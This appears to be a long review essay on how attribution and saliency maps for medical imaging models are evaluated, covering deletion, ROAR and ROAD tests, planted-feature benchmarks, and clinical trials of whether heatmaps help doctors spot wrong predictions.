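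That argument doesn't cover a network in which every layer is random, but Yona and Greenfeld (2021) offer another in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. If an image contains only a handwritten digit, even a random network may respond mostly to the digit, which is also what a correct map for the trained network would highlight. They therefore put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and let only one of them determine the label. Guided backpropagation then highlighted both photographs for a random network and only the espresso for the trained one. The evidence is limited to example images, but it shows that the method can pass the test when the task allows the correct maps for the two networks to differ. The networks in the ECG study described earlier received one heartbeat at a time, so some of the resemblance found after full randomisation could have the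 same cause.

Sarpong and Commey call the randomisation checks necessary but not sufficient. "Necessary" is slightly too strong, because a faithful map need not change if the randomisation leaves what the network responds to unchanged.

### Deleting and inserting

*RISE* (2018) proposed the deletion and insertion curves that most later studies use. Deletion removes the highest-scored few per cent of the input, runs the model, records the predicted probability, and repeats until nothing is left. The faster the probability falls, the smaller the area under the curve and the better the map. Insertion starts from a blank or blurred input and adds the highest-scored parts first, so a larger area is better.

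Suppose a risk score is 0.6*a* + 0.3*b* + 0.1*c*, all three inputs are 1, and deleting an input sets it to 0. Deleting the inputs from most to least important lowers the score from 1 to 0.4, 0.1 and 0, and the area under the deletion curve is 0.33. In the reverse order, the score falls from 1 to 0.9, 0.6 and 0, and the area is 0.67. But an attribution map that gives the inputs scores of 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01 also gets 0.33, because the test uses only their order. A doctor therefore can't conclude from a good deletion result that the first input accounts for 97% of the risk.

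Deletion and insertion tests can favour different maps. According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), sharp maps do better at deletion and spread-out maps at insertion, and deletion is preferable because its first steps stay close to the real image. *TimeREISE* (2022) applied both tests to time series, using average values as the filler, and reports that the noisy, spiky maps of gradient methods are better suited to insertion. The link between sharp maps and deletion evidently doesn't carry over from photographs to time series.

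A more serious problem is that a damaged input is off-manifold, meaning it is unlike the data the network was trained on. Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in photographs with the average colour, and a network's accuracy fell from 77% to 0.5%. When they trained a new network on images damaged in the same way, it reached 64%. Most of the information had survived, so most of the original drop occurred because the damaged images were unlike the first network's training data. A deletion test can therefore favour whichever attribution map produces the strangest images. *Hidden Monotonicity* (Zimmermann and Loho, 2026) reports a removal measure on which a random ranking beat Integrated Gradients, occlusion and four other standard methods, although all six were much better than the random ranking at locating the object in the picture.

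### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues' remedy is ROAR (remove and retrain). They remove the highest-scored pixels from every training and test image, train a new network from scratch on the altered images, and measure its accuracy. Because the new network was trained on images with missing pixels, a drop in accuracy should mean that removing the pixels removed useful information. On three photograph datasets, the gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random ranking. Two methods that combine the gradients of many noisy copies of an image, by averaging their squares or taking their variance, did far better.

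However, ROAR tests a retrained model, not the one that produced the map. If two blood tests always agree and the original model uses only one, removing that one doesn't reduce the retrained model's accuracy, because it can learn from the other. A correct map would therefore look worthless until both tests were removed.

The artificial data that Hooker and colleagues use to defend retraining show the same gap. Only 4 of the 16 variables carry information about the label, but all 16 share a much larger noise term. When the researchers removed the 12 uninformative variables first, the original linear model quickly got worse, while the models retrained under ROAR did not. They count this as a success for ROAR. But a linear model can use those 12 variables to estimate the noise and subtract it from the other four, just as a model can use the sensor on a faulty laboratory analyser. The original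 model got worse because it used them. ROAR measures where the data hold information about the label, which can differ from what a particular model relies on.

The shape of the removed region also matters. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed half of each image in a collection of bird photographs. Accuracy after retraining was 71% when the missing pixels were scattered at random and 28% when they formed one random rectangle, though neither pattern contains any information about the model. Blurring the maps of real methods, which can't add such information either, improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. A method can therefore beat scattered random pixels just because its maps are blotchy. Random blotches of the same size would be a fairer comparison.

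### Filling the gaps realistically

The outline of the missing pixels can even reveal the label. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, trained a network only on black-and-white masks showing which pixels were missing. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for complete images. If a map correctly covers a tumour on the left or right, for example, a retrained network can still identify the side from the position of the hole, so the map scores badly even though it is correct.

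Their alternative, ROAD (remove and debias), hides the hole. It replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, plus a little noise:

$$x_{i,j}=\tfrac{1}{6}\,(\text{sum of the 4 direct neighbours})+\tfrac{1}{12}\,(\text{sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours})$$

ROAD fills in each removed pixel from its neighbours. Where neighbours are missing too, it solves the equations for the missing pixels together. With a fixed filler colour, removing the highest-scored pixels first and removing the lowest-scored first gave almost uncorrelated rankings of eight attribution methods (−0.01). With ROAD's filling, the correlation was 0.61. Retraining the model then made little difference to the rankings, so ROAD omits it and takes less than 1% of ROAR's computing time.

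Consistency between the two removal orders doesn't prove that either is right. Blurring the maps improved ROAD results in 78 of Song and colleagues' 81 comparisons, so ROAD is still biased towards blotchy maps. ROAD also fills in removed values from their neighbours, which can restore the information it was supposed to remove. If a map marks only the middle of a large tumour, ROAD fills the middle with more tumour. Similarly, a lactate value carried forward for six hours has neighbours identical to itself.

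### Breast MRI with four kinds of removal

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (September 2026), Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen show how much can depend on the filling. They used 1,022 MRI scans of single breasts, labelled "no lesion", "benign" or "malignant". They trained a vision transformer on 792 scans and tested it on 116. The network cuts each slice of a scan into patches and combines them with attention weights.

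They compared seven attribution methods. Last-layer Attention and Attention Rollout use only the attention weights. Grad-SAM, Gradient Attention Rollout and GMAR combine the weights with gradients. The other two are Grad-CAM and HiResCAM, a variant that multiplies gradients and activity position by position. They removed patches in four ways. Three replaced the patch with a black value, a white value or the scan's own darkest value, with the black and white values far outside the range of any test scan. The fourth, attention masking, kept the patch out of the network's computation. The table gives the area under the deletion curve (lower is better) for the methods that explain a particular class.

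| Ranking | Black | White | Darkest value in scan | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| GMAR | 0.355 | 0.369 | 0.376 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black patches, all the methods score about the same as random ranking, with HiResCAM slightly worse. With attention masking, every method clearly beats random ranking. (Another table in the study gives GMAR 0.445 under attention masking, which is still better than random.) The probabilities of the three classes add up to 1 and the areas are averaged over the classes, so a network that gave the same output for every damaged scan would score about 0.333 with any ranking. The scores with black patches are close to that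 value, so a few black patches probably stopped the network from responding to the rest of the scan.

Poolpol and colleagues conclude that rankings depend strongly on the kind of removal, but their table supports a narrower claim, that the choice of filling mainly decided whether the test could detect a difference at all. The same two methods lead in all four columns, and replacing patches with the darkest value in the scan separates the methods from random ranking almost as well as attention masking does.

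Much of Grad-CAM's lead came from explaining the right class. When the researchers averaged its maps over the three classes, its area under attention masking rose from 0.336 to 0.475, which is worse than the 0.407 for Last-layer Attention, a method that can't distinguish between classes.

The network was only 57% accurate and found 53% of the malignant cases. Poolpol and colleagues rightly reply that a map should be faithful to a weak model too. But a network with low confidence has less of it to lose when patches are removed, and Poolpol and colleagues concede that the methods may rank differently on a stronger network. In the ECG study, Grad-CAM came last in a similar test.

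### Twenty measures, many rankings

*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, by Klein, Lüth and colleagues, examines on a much larger scale how results depend on the test used. Its benchmark, LATEC, compares 17 attribution methods on 20 measures, 11 of them for faithfulness. The data include retinal scans and three-dimensional medical images of organs, adrenal glands and blood vessels. The table shows how four of the methods rank on insertion, deletion and ROAD, from 1 (best) to 17 (worst). Expected Gradients averages Integrated Gradients over baselines drawn from real data.

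| Method | 2D images: insertion, deletion, ROAD | 3D images: insertion, deletion, ROAD |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 5, 1, 12 | 13, 4, 9 |
| Expected Gradients | 1, 4, 7 | 9, 1, 4 |
| Grad-CAM | 11, 12, 4 | 16, 16, 15 |
| LIME | 17, 17, 10 | 6, 13, 5 |

On 2D images, Integrated Gradients ranked first of 17 methods by deletion but twelfth by ROAD, so how faithful it appeared in a paper could depend on which measure the paper reported. The faithfulness measures agreed about a method's rank significantly better than random rankings would in only 44% of the cases with 2D images.

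Klein and colleagues recommend using many measures, reporting how far they disagree, and trying Expected Gradients first. Using many measures makes it harder to report only the most favorable test, but it doesn't remove errors that the tests share, and several of the 11 measures work by removing inputs. The ranking also only compares the methods with each other, so the best of the 17 could still be too unfaithful for a doctor to use.

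### Planted features and bright ones

Researchers can test an attribution method against a known answer by planting a feature in the data. Sarpong and Commey describe a protocol from text classification in which researchers insert a shortcut into the training data, confirm that the trained model uses it, and check whether the attribution method ranks it near the top. The confirmation is essential because a model may ignore the planted feature and learn something else. In the brain MRI study, SmoothGrad did well on the deletion test but placed almost none of its scores inside the artificial tumours, a weakness that deletion had missed. Success on planted features shows only that a method can find that kind of feature in that kind of model.

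It may not even show that much if the planted feature is conspicuous. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell 4,800 photographs of cats from 4,800 of dogs, in three versions:

- **Informative:** 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark.
- **Uninformative:** half of each had it.
- **Absent:** no training image had it.

The networks in the informative version used the watermark. Their AUROC was 0.92 on similar images but fell to 0.79 when the watermark no longer went with dogs. For five attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP, Clark and colleagues divided the average score in the watermark's area by the average over the whole image. This ratio was about 2 for images with a watermark and about 1 for the same images without it in all three versions, although one would expect much higher attributions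 for the watermark in the informative version than in the others. The presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio, while whether it had been informative or uninformative in training explained at most 3%.

They then reversed the coding of brightness so that dark pixels had high numbers. The pictures stayed the same, but GradientSHAP and one other method now gave the watermark lower scores than the same area without it. A baseline of zero would have this effect, as it did for the recoded digits, so the baseline may explain part of the finding. Two methods still highlighted the watermark, which suggests they were responding to its sharp edges instead.

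Clark and colleagues go somewhat too far in taking the results as evidence that attributions depend mostly on the image and very little on what the model has learned. A network can respond to a watermark that carries no information, either to subtract it from the animal underneath or because the network was trained without watermarks, and a faithful map should then highlight it. The study didn't measure how much removing the watermark changed each network's output. Still, the maps were nearly the same for networks that relied on the watermark to recognise dogs and networks that had no reason to, so they would do little to help a developer find out which networks had learned the shortcut.

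In a medical benchmark, a bright artificial lesion in a dark brain is a poor test of an attribution method, because a method that highlights anything bright would find it even if its output did not depend on the network. A better benchmark would include an equally bright mark unrelated to the label, and lesions that blend into the surrounding tissue.

### A test for a model with scans and records

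For a model that reads a scan, clinical notes and a week of laboratory values, the planted test should contain the kinds of pattern that make such data difficult. Researchers could take real patients' data and define a positive case as an inserted lesion together with a rise in creatinine. Other patients would have an equally bright but meaningless mark in the scan, or a creatinine level that is high but steady. After training, the researchers would remove the lesion and flatten the rise, separately and together, to confirm that the model had learned the rule. Because they know the rule, they could tell that an attribution method had failed if it highlighted the meaningless mark as strongly as the lesion, or gave patients with steady creatinine the same map as those with rising creatinine.

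Deletion on the real model can then show whether the method still works outside the artificial task. Each modality should be tested separately, because fifteen words and fifteen hours of measurements are not equal amounts of data. The random deletions used for comparison should match the real ones in shape, with patches of the same size or stretches of time of the same length. When a measurement is deleted, any values carried forward from it must be deleted too, or the model will still use the copies. The deleted data must be replaced in at least two realistic ways, since a ranking that holds for only one of them may be caused by the replacement values.

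The sizes of the scores need a test of their own. Sarpong and Commey describe a measure called infidelity, which compares the change that the scores imply with the change that occurs. In a simple version, with *S* for a randomly chosen set of inputs to remove, it is

$$\mathbb{E}_S\Big[\Big(\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i-\big[f(x)-f(x\text{ without }S)\big]\Big)^2\Big]$$

In the infection alarm with two redundant positive tests, removing one test leaves the output unchanged, but the Shapley values of 0.5 imply a drop of 0.5. The squared error is 0.25, so this measure detects the mistake of reading those values as the effect of removing one test. The sets should include inputs from different modalities, since a scan and a note may affect the output only in combination.

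The randomisation checks are mainly useful for rejecting attribution methods, and only when the task allows the attribution map to change. All the tests should be repeated on several separately trained copies of the model, because a method can do well on one copy and badly on another.

Deletion takes much less computation than ROAR because it needs no retraining. With 1,000 patients, 20 removal steps, two replacements, and one attribution map compared with ten random rankings, the deletion test takes 440,000 model runs, or about 73 minutes at a hundredth of a second per run.

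## Do explanations help anyone notice that a prediction is wrong?

The usual argument for showing doctors an attribution map is that it works as a safety check. For example, if chest X-ray software reports a collapsed lung but the map highlights a metal clip near the shoulder, the doctor can see that the network responded to the wrong thing and overrule it. In *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, Borra, Dey and colleagues (2026) argue that explanations of predictions from cancer scans let physicians compare those predictions with what they know about the disease and notice when a model relies on an artefact.

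Checking the map can help a doctor catch wrong predictions only if their maps look odd more often than those of right predictions. If the map looks odd for 20% of both, a doctor who overrules the model whenever the map looks odd does no better than one who overrules it at random. The doctor also has to notice the odd map and act on it, and tests of faithfulness can't measure whether doctors do.

### Where the maps point

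Early studies tested whether saliency maps highlight the abnormality. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta et al., 2022) compared seven methods with radiologists on ten conditions, and all seven located the abnormalities less well than the radiologists did. Grad-CAM was generally the best method, but it fell furthest behind the radiologists on abnormalities that were small or had complex shapes. It did better when the network was more confident. If badly placed maps mostly accompany low confidence, a doctor could get the same warning from the confidence value.

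Scans with many slices are harder. Müller-Franzes, Khader and colleagues (2025), in *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, compared two kinds of network on breast MRI, chest CT and knee MRI. One was a 3D ResNet, a standard convolutional network that processes the whole scan at once, which they explained with Grad-CAM. The other was their own design, which turns each slice into a list of numbers and combines the slices with attention weights. These weights also serve as its map. A radiologist who did not know which network a map came from judged 50 maps of each kind per dataset:

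| Scan | Grad-CAM, right slice | Grad-CAM, core of the lesion | Attention, right slice | Attention, core of the lesion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast MRI | 23 | 0 | 40 | 26 |
| Chest CT | 14 | 0 | 49 | 28 |
| Knee MRI | 0 | 0 | 47 | 3 |
| All 150 | 37 | 0 | 136 | 57 |

The ResNet classified well on two of the three tasks, with an AUROC of 0.91 for breast cancer and 0.92 for malignant lung nodules, but none of its maps pointed to the core of a lesion. The ratings aren't enough to tell whether the network or Grad-CAM caused this. Grad-CAM's coarse grid is probably part of the cause, because stretching a few cells over a whole scan spreads the colour across many slices. On the knee scans, the ResNet's AUROC was only 0.69, so there may have been little evidence to highlight.

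The attention maps did much better, but the comparison changes both the network and the explanation method, and it relies on one radiologist's judgement. Even these maps missed the core of the lesion in 93 of 150 cases.

Such tests also need a real lesion to compare the map with. A false alarm has no lesion, so a method could do well on all of them without helping anyone recognise a false alarm.

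### Can a map reveal an error at a new hospital?

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested the safety argument directly in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* They trained a convolutional network (DenseNet-121) and a vision transformer on chest X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center in the United States. They then tested both on 21,834 other X-rays from the same hospital, 720 from Stanford and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi. The networks checked each image for up to 12 findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. Each network made 303,768 decisions, one for each pair of X-ray and finding.

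There were many errors to detect. Depending on the network and the hospital, between 47% and 66% of reported findings were false alarms. Some thresholds also failed when the networks were used at a different hospital. At Stanford, DenseNet-121 detected under 1% of cases of fluid in the lungs (oedema), compared with 42% at the training hospital, although it still ranked patients with oedema above those without it fairly well.

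To measure whether a map looked plausible, they outlined the region of the chest that contains the heart and lungs, and computed an enrichment score:

$$E=\frac{\text{attribution inside the chest region}\,/\,\text{all attribution}}{\text{area of the chest region}\,/\,\text{area of the image}}$$

If the region covers 60% of the image and contains 90% of the attribution, *E* is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. If the attribution is spread evenly over the image, *E* is 1. A hospital could compute this score for every new patient because it doesn't require a diagnosis.

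They fixed three hypotheses in advance:

1. Maps for the same finding become less concentrated on the chest at a new hospital.
2. False alarms have less concentrated maps than correct findings.
3. At a new hospital, adding *E* to the network's confidence makes it easier to detect errors.

The first hypothesis held for DenseNet-121 within individual findings. Maps became less concentrated for five of six findings at Stanford and four of ten in Hanoi, and more concentrated for none. But the transformer's maps became more concentrated overall at Stanford, and in Hanoi some became more concentrated and others less. A change in the maps can therefore show that something is different at the new hospital, but not whether the predictions have become less reliable.

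For the third hypothesis, they built an error detector from two signs of confidence. The margin *m* is the distance between the network's output and the threshold for reporting a finding, and *g* is the difference between its outputs for the X-ray and for a mirror image of it. The full detector estimates the probability that a decision is correct as

$$s=\sigma(\gamma_0+\gamma_1 m+\gamma_2 g+\gamma_3 E)$$

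where σ turns any number into a probability. They fitted the weights γ on half of the test patients from the training hospital and compared the detector with a version that left out *E*. The table gives the AUROC for telling correct findings from false alarms, using Grad-CAM maps:

| Hospital | DenseNet-121, *E* alone | DenseNet-121, margin alone | DenseNet-121, change from adding *E* | Transformer, *E* alone | Transformer, change from adding *E* |
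|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 | +0.002 | 0.524 | 0.000 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 | −0.009 | 0.536 | +0.005 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 | −0.023 | 0.522 | +0.002 |

On its own, the enrichment score did about as well as guessing except for DenseNet-121 in Hanoi, where the margin still did better. Adding the enrichment score to the detector never helped noticeably, and the confidence intervals rule out a gain of more than 0.011 for either network at any hospital. Confidence was a modest but useful guide. Keeping the half of DenseNet-121's findings with the largest margins lowered the share of false alarms in Hanoi from 57% to 42%, while keeping the half with the highest enrichment lowered it to 50%. At the training hospital, selecting by enrichment slightly raised the share of false alarms.

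The drop of 0.023 in Hanoi is perhaps the most worrying result for a hospital that buys a model from elsewhere. At the training hospital, findings whose maps concentrated on the chest were slightly more often wrong at a given level of confidence, so the detector learned a negative weight for *E* (−0.071). In Hanoi, findings with concentrated maps were more often right, but the detector still penalised them. LIME and SHAP maps shifted in the same direction, so Grad-CAM alone can't explain the shift. Refitting the detector on Vietnamese data made the weight positive (+0.348), but the gain of 0.009 was still statistically indistinguishable from zero.

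Chapagai and colleagues suspect that much of the reversal comes from the mix of findings. Suppose maps for enlarged hearts have an *E* of 1.8 and maps for thickened pleura (the lining of the lungs) have an *E* of 1.4, whether or not the finding is correct. At one hospital, 30% of the heart findings and 50% of the pleura findings are correct. At another, the figures are 70% and 40%. A high *E* then accompanies errors at the first hospital and correct answers at the second, even though *E* can't separate correct from incorrect predictions of the same finding. In the study, DenseNet-121's median AUROC of *E* within single findings was 0.51 at the training hospital and 0.53 in Hanoi, which fits this explanation.

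Enrichment did carry some information about missed findings. When DenseNet-121 missed a finding, its map was usually more concentrated on the chest than when there was nothing to find, probably because the network had detected evidence too weak to reach the threshold. The margin already identifies most of these near misses. Adding *E* raised the AUROC for detecting them by 0.02 to 0.05 in some cases, but only after refitting with diagnoses from the new hospital. Those diagnoses would probably be more useful for correcting the thresholds.

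The study may understate how useful the maps are, because enrichment measures only whether the colour lies on the chest, and a radiologist can see much more. If the map for a false pneumonia finding highlights a patch of lung, *E* is high, but the radiologist might look at the patch again, see healthy tissue and reject the finding. Chapagai and colleagues did not test this with radiologists. The labels at the training hospital came from written reports and contain mistakes, so some of its "false alarms" were probably correct findings. The results from the other hospitals are more trustworthy because their labels came from a consensus of several radiologists.

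Some evidence suggests that explanations can help. In *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs*, the spread of Grad-CAM's colour helped separate right from wrong predictions. A laboratory would still need to know whether this catches errors that the network's own uncertainty misses. Many papers don't compare right and wrong predictions. *PulmoX-Net*, for example, reports that clinicians gave 100 chest X-ray maps an average plausibility score of 4.39 out of 5, but all 100 came from correct predictions. Plausibility scores can help detect errors only if the maps of wrong predictions score lower.

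### Why a confident mistake has a convincing map

In some networks, the map and the prediction are two views of the same numbers. DenseNet-121 ends with a stack of coarse grids *A<sub>k</sub>*, each measuring 10 × 10 cells in this study. The network averages each grid over all its cells and adds up the averages with weights *w<sub>k</sub>* to get the score *z* for a finding. With *H* × *W* cells and a constant *b*, that is

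$$z=b+\sum_k w_k\,\frac{1}{HW}\sum_u A_k(u)$$

where *u* runs over the cells. One can also apply the weights first, cell by cell, which gives the class activation map *M(u)* = Σ<sub>k</sub> *w<sub>k</sub>A<sub>k</sub>(u)*. Adding up the map over all cells then gives back the score:

$$\sum_u M(u)=HW\,(z-b)$$

For this kind of network, Grad-CAM produces the same map with the negative values set to zero. The map therefore shows the same evidence as the score, broken down by position.

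In a grid of four cells with a constant of zero, a map with 8 in one lung cell and 0 elsewhere gives a score of 8/4 = 2. So does a map with 2 in every cell, or one with 8 in a corner that contains only a hospital's label. A high score therefore guarantees that the map has strong values somewhere, whether the prediction is right or wrong. The map adds only the location of those values. Their location could expose a network that relies on the corner, but fewer than 3% of DenseNet-121's reported findings had an enrichment below 1. Its false alarms, like its correct findings, mostly came from strong evidence inside the chest.

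A doctor may nonetheless treat the map as a second opinion. Suppose 40% of a model's findings are correct, and the doctor assumes that a plausible map accompanies 90% of the correct findings but only 30% of the false ones. After seeing a plausible map, the doctor should then believe the finding with a probability of

$$\frac{0.9\times 0.4}{0.9\times 0.4+0.3\times 0.6}=0.67$$

If plausible maps actually accompany 90% of the false findings too, the probability is still 40%. The map has raised the doctor's trust from 40% to 67% without adding any evidence, and it has raised it equally for false and correct findings. This can worsen automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny.

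### What clinicians do with the maps

The best-known trial is by Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each read short case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Two cases came without AI. Six came with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a model with a deliberate systematic bias. They randomly assigned 231 participants to see the predictions alone and 226 to see them with heatmaps.

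A biased model might, for instance, underestimate heart failure in women because doctors had underdiagnosed them in the training data, an example in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The researchers expected heatmaps to undo part of the harm, according to the trial's registration, Veeva's *Human algorithm interactions for acute respiratory failure diagnosis*. Without AI, participants were right in 73.0% of their judgements. The table shows the change in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals:

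| Model | Predictions alone | Predictions and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With heatmaps, participants who saw the biased model still did much worse than with no AI at all, even though they could check its predictions against the patient's history and laboratory results. The heatmaps recovered an estimated 2.3 points, but the interval runs from a loss of 2.7 to a gain of 7.2, so they might have undone almost two thirds of the damage or made it slightly worse. The trial therefore doesn't prove that heatmaps are useless against a biased model, but it does show that nobody should rely on them. There was also no sign that heatmaps made participants more gullible, since the estimates with heatmaps were slightly better for both models.

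Newer trials have mostly found the same. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Of the 33 studies that measured trust, 24 found that explanations raised it. Only six studies explicitly tested whether explanations protect against wrong predictions. Two found a benefit, and both used special designs, such as showing similar cases or arguments for and against a diagnosis. Two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results.

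Several of the trials they describe bear directly on attribution maps:

- Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the model's predictions, and to 88.5% with SmoothGrad maps as well, a further gain too small to be statistically significant. Of the decisions they changed after seeing a map, 31% were changes for the worse.
- Forty-five emergency physicians saw predictions and Grad-CAM maps for chest X-rays during their normal work. They did not change their diagnoses.
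- Ninety-two radiologists made 2,760 decisions with or without heatmaps. The heatmaps did not make them less likely to follow wrong suggestions, though the researchers had drawn these maps by hand.
- An eye-tracking study found that physicians looked no longer at the explanation when the AI's advice was unsafe.

Ud Din and colleagues rated about 60% of the studies as having a high risk of bias, mostly because few clinicians took part. One of the two studies that found harm had only ten participants, who followed the model in 86% of cases even when the researchers had picked cases it got wrong. The review covers only images, so it doesn't show how doctors would use a map of a week of intensive-care data, which is harder to check at a glance than an X-ray.

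Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians for *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*. 88% thought it important for AI to explain its diagnosis, and half trusted false diagnoses that came with an explanation. The 50% figure is an average across all the kinds of explanation tested, so it can't show how many physicians would have trusted the same diagnoses without an explanation.

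Experience seems to affect whether explanations help, but it isn't clear how. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites research by Gaube and colleagues in which less experienced clinicians benefited most from explanations and experts hardly benefited. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes skin-diagnosis experiments by Xu and colleagues in which explanations increased automation bias in lay people, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice. Both results could be true, because people who know less have more to gain from a correct explanation and are less able to recognise a wrong one.

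### What surgeons prefer to see

Khan, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, asked 47 neurosurgeons what they would want beside the AI's output during pituitary surgery. The surgeons saw an image from an operation in which AI had outlined the anatomy, together with five possible additions in random order. Their average satisfaction scores, out of 5, were:

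| Display | Score |
|---|---|
| Map of how certain the model is at each point | 4.18 |
| Certainty of each structure as a percentage | 4.08 |
| Similarity of the scene to the training images | 3.80 |
| The most similar training images | 3.68 |
| Saliency map | 3.62 |

The surgeons ranked the saliency map fourth of the five options, not significantly above the outlines alone. One surgeon objected that it shows where the model is looking but "not whether it's confident about its predictions". Others pointed out that it highlighted the most obvious structures, while the danger lies at the boundaries between them.

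Khan and colleagues drew the displays by hand with invented values, so the surgeons were rating the idea of a saliency map, not the quality of any method. The ratings also measure preference, which was a poor guide to faithfulness in the earlier brain-tumour study. But the surgeons' preference for certainty agrees with Chapagai and colleagues' finding that confidence is the better guide to errors.

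Showing a model's uncertainty doesn't solve the problem either. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts classified blood cells with a model that displayed its uncertainty. They still agreed with its wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. Explaining the source of the uncertainty made them less confident in wrong predictions with high uncertainty, but the reported improvement did not extend to wrong predictions with low uncertainty, where doctors most need help.

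### Finding a shortcut is a different task

Attribution maps have a better record of exposing what a model has learned in general. DeGrave and colleagues used saliency maps and other methods to examine networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays. *Image Embeddings Extracted from CNNs Outperform Other Transfer Learning Approaches* reports that the networks relied on side markers, annotations and image borders instead of signs of disease in the lungs. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model by Deasy and colleagues that predicted deaths in intensive care from a huge number of variables in patient records. A closer look showed that a visit from a priest was a strong predictor.

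Finding a shortcut doesn't show that a prediction is wrong, as the priest example illustrates. Staff presumably call a priest when they already expect the patient to die, so a prediction based on the visit will often be right. A doctor who overruled the model whenever the map highlighted the priest would usually make the prediction worse. The shortcut still matters to the developer, because the prediction reflects a judgement the staff have already made, and the model may fail at a hospital where priests visit everyone.

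A shortcut is also easier to detect across many scans than in one. Suppose a noisy method highlights the corner label on 10% of scans when the network ignores the label and on 20% when the network relies on it. Over 1,000 scans, a developer would expect about 100 highlighted corners in the first case and 200 in the second. Chance moves these counts by only about 10, so the two cases are easy to tell apart. For a single patient, a highlighted corner only doubles the odds that the network relies on the label. Even if the network does rely on it, the prediction may be correct. If 90% of the labelled scans at that hospital show a tumour, predicting a tumour from the label alone is right nine times out of ten.

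Averaging many maps removes random noise but not a method's systematic bias. If a method highlights every sharp edge, averaging a thousand maps will make the edges stand out more clearly. In the watermark study in the previous section, the maps highlighted the watermark about equally whether or not it had been informative in training. A developer who finds a suspicious pattern should therefore erase the marker from the images and check whether the predictions change before concluding that the model relies on it.

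Sigut, Fumero and colleagues (2023), in *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, pooled maps without taking this last step. They trained 20 networks to recognise glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, in photographs of the retina. They then applied nine attribution methods and counted how often each region of the image was ranked most relevant. The background was among the most influential regions, and the results agreed little with the regions that ophthalmologists examine. The networks might be relying on a shortcut or on a real sign of disease that doctors don't use, or the maps might be wrong. Blanking out the background and rerunning the networks would narrow down these possibilities.

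Some shortcuts don't show up in any attribution map because they have no particular location. If a hospital scans its sickest patients on an older machine that makes the whole image slightly grainier, a network can learn to predict illness from the grain. It may respond to the grain in the lungs as much as anywhere else, and the map would then highlight a plausible patch of lung. Running the model on scans of healthy people from the older machine would expose the problem without any map.

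## Should attribution be repaired, replaced or restricted in medicine?

Running a model on healthy people's scans from the older machine is a form of validation. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued that many people rely on explanations when they should rely on validation. In their view, explaining a single prediction falsely reassures doctors.

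Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, set out the critics' case before answering it. Critics argue that a post-hoc explanation only approximates the model and so may misdescribe it. They also argue that even an accurate explanation is no reason to believe the prediction. For example, a map can correctly show that a network diagnosed a tumour because of a bright spot, but the spot may not be a tumour.

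The X-ray study in the previous section supports the critics. The researchers discovered the failures at Stanford by comparing predictions with diagnoses, and the maps hardly helped to detect errors. But validation measures how often a model is right, so it can't show whether the model is right about a particular patient. A network that relies on a hospital's corner label will also pass every test on images with the same labels.

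Hatherley and colleagues reply that human experts' explanations often don't match how they reached a judgement, and we rely on them anyway. This helps the critics more than it seems to, because a hospital trusts a radiologist largely for their training and record of correct diagnoses, which is closer to validation than to explanation.

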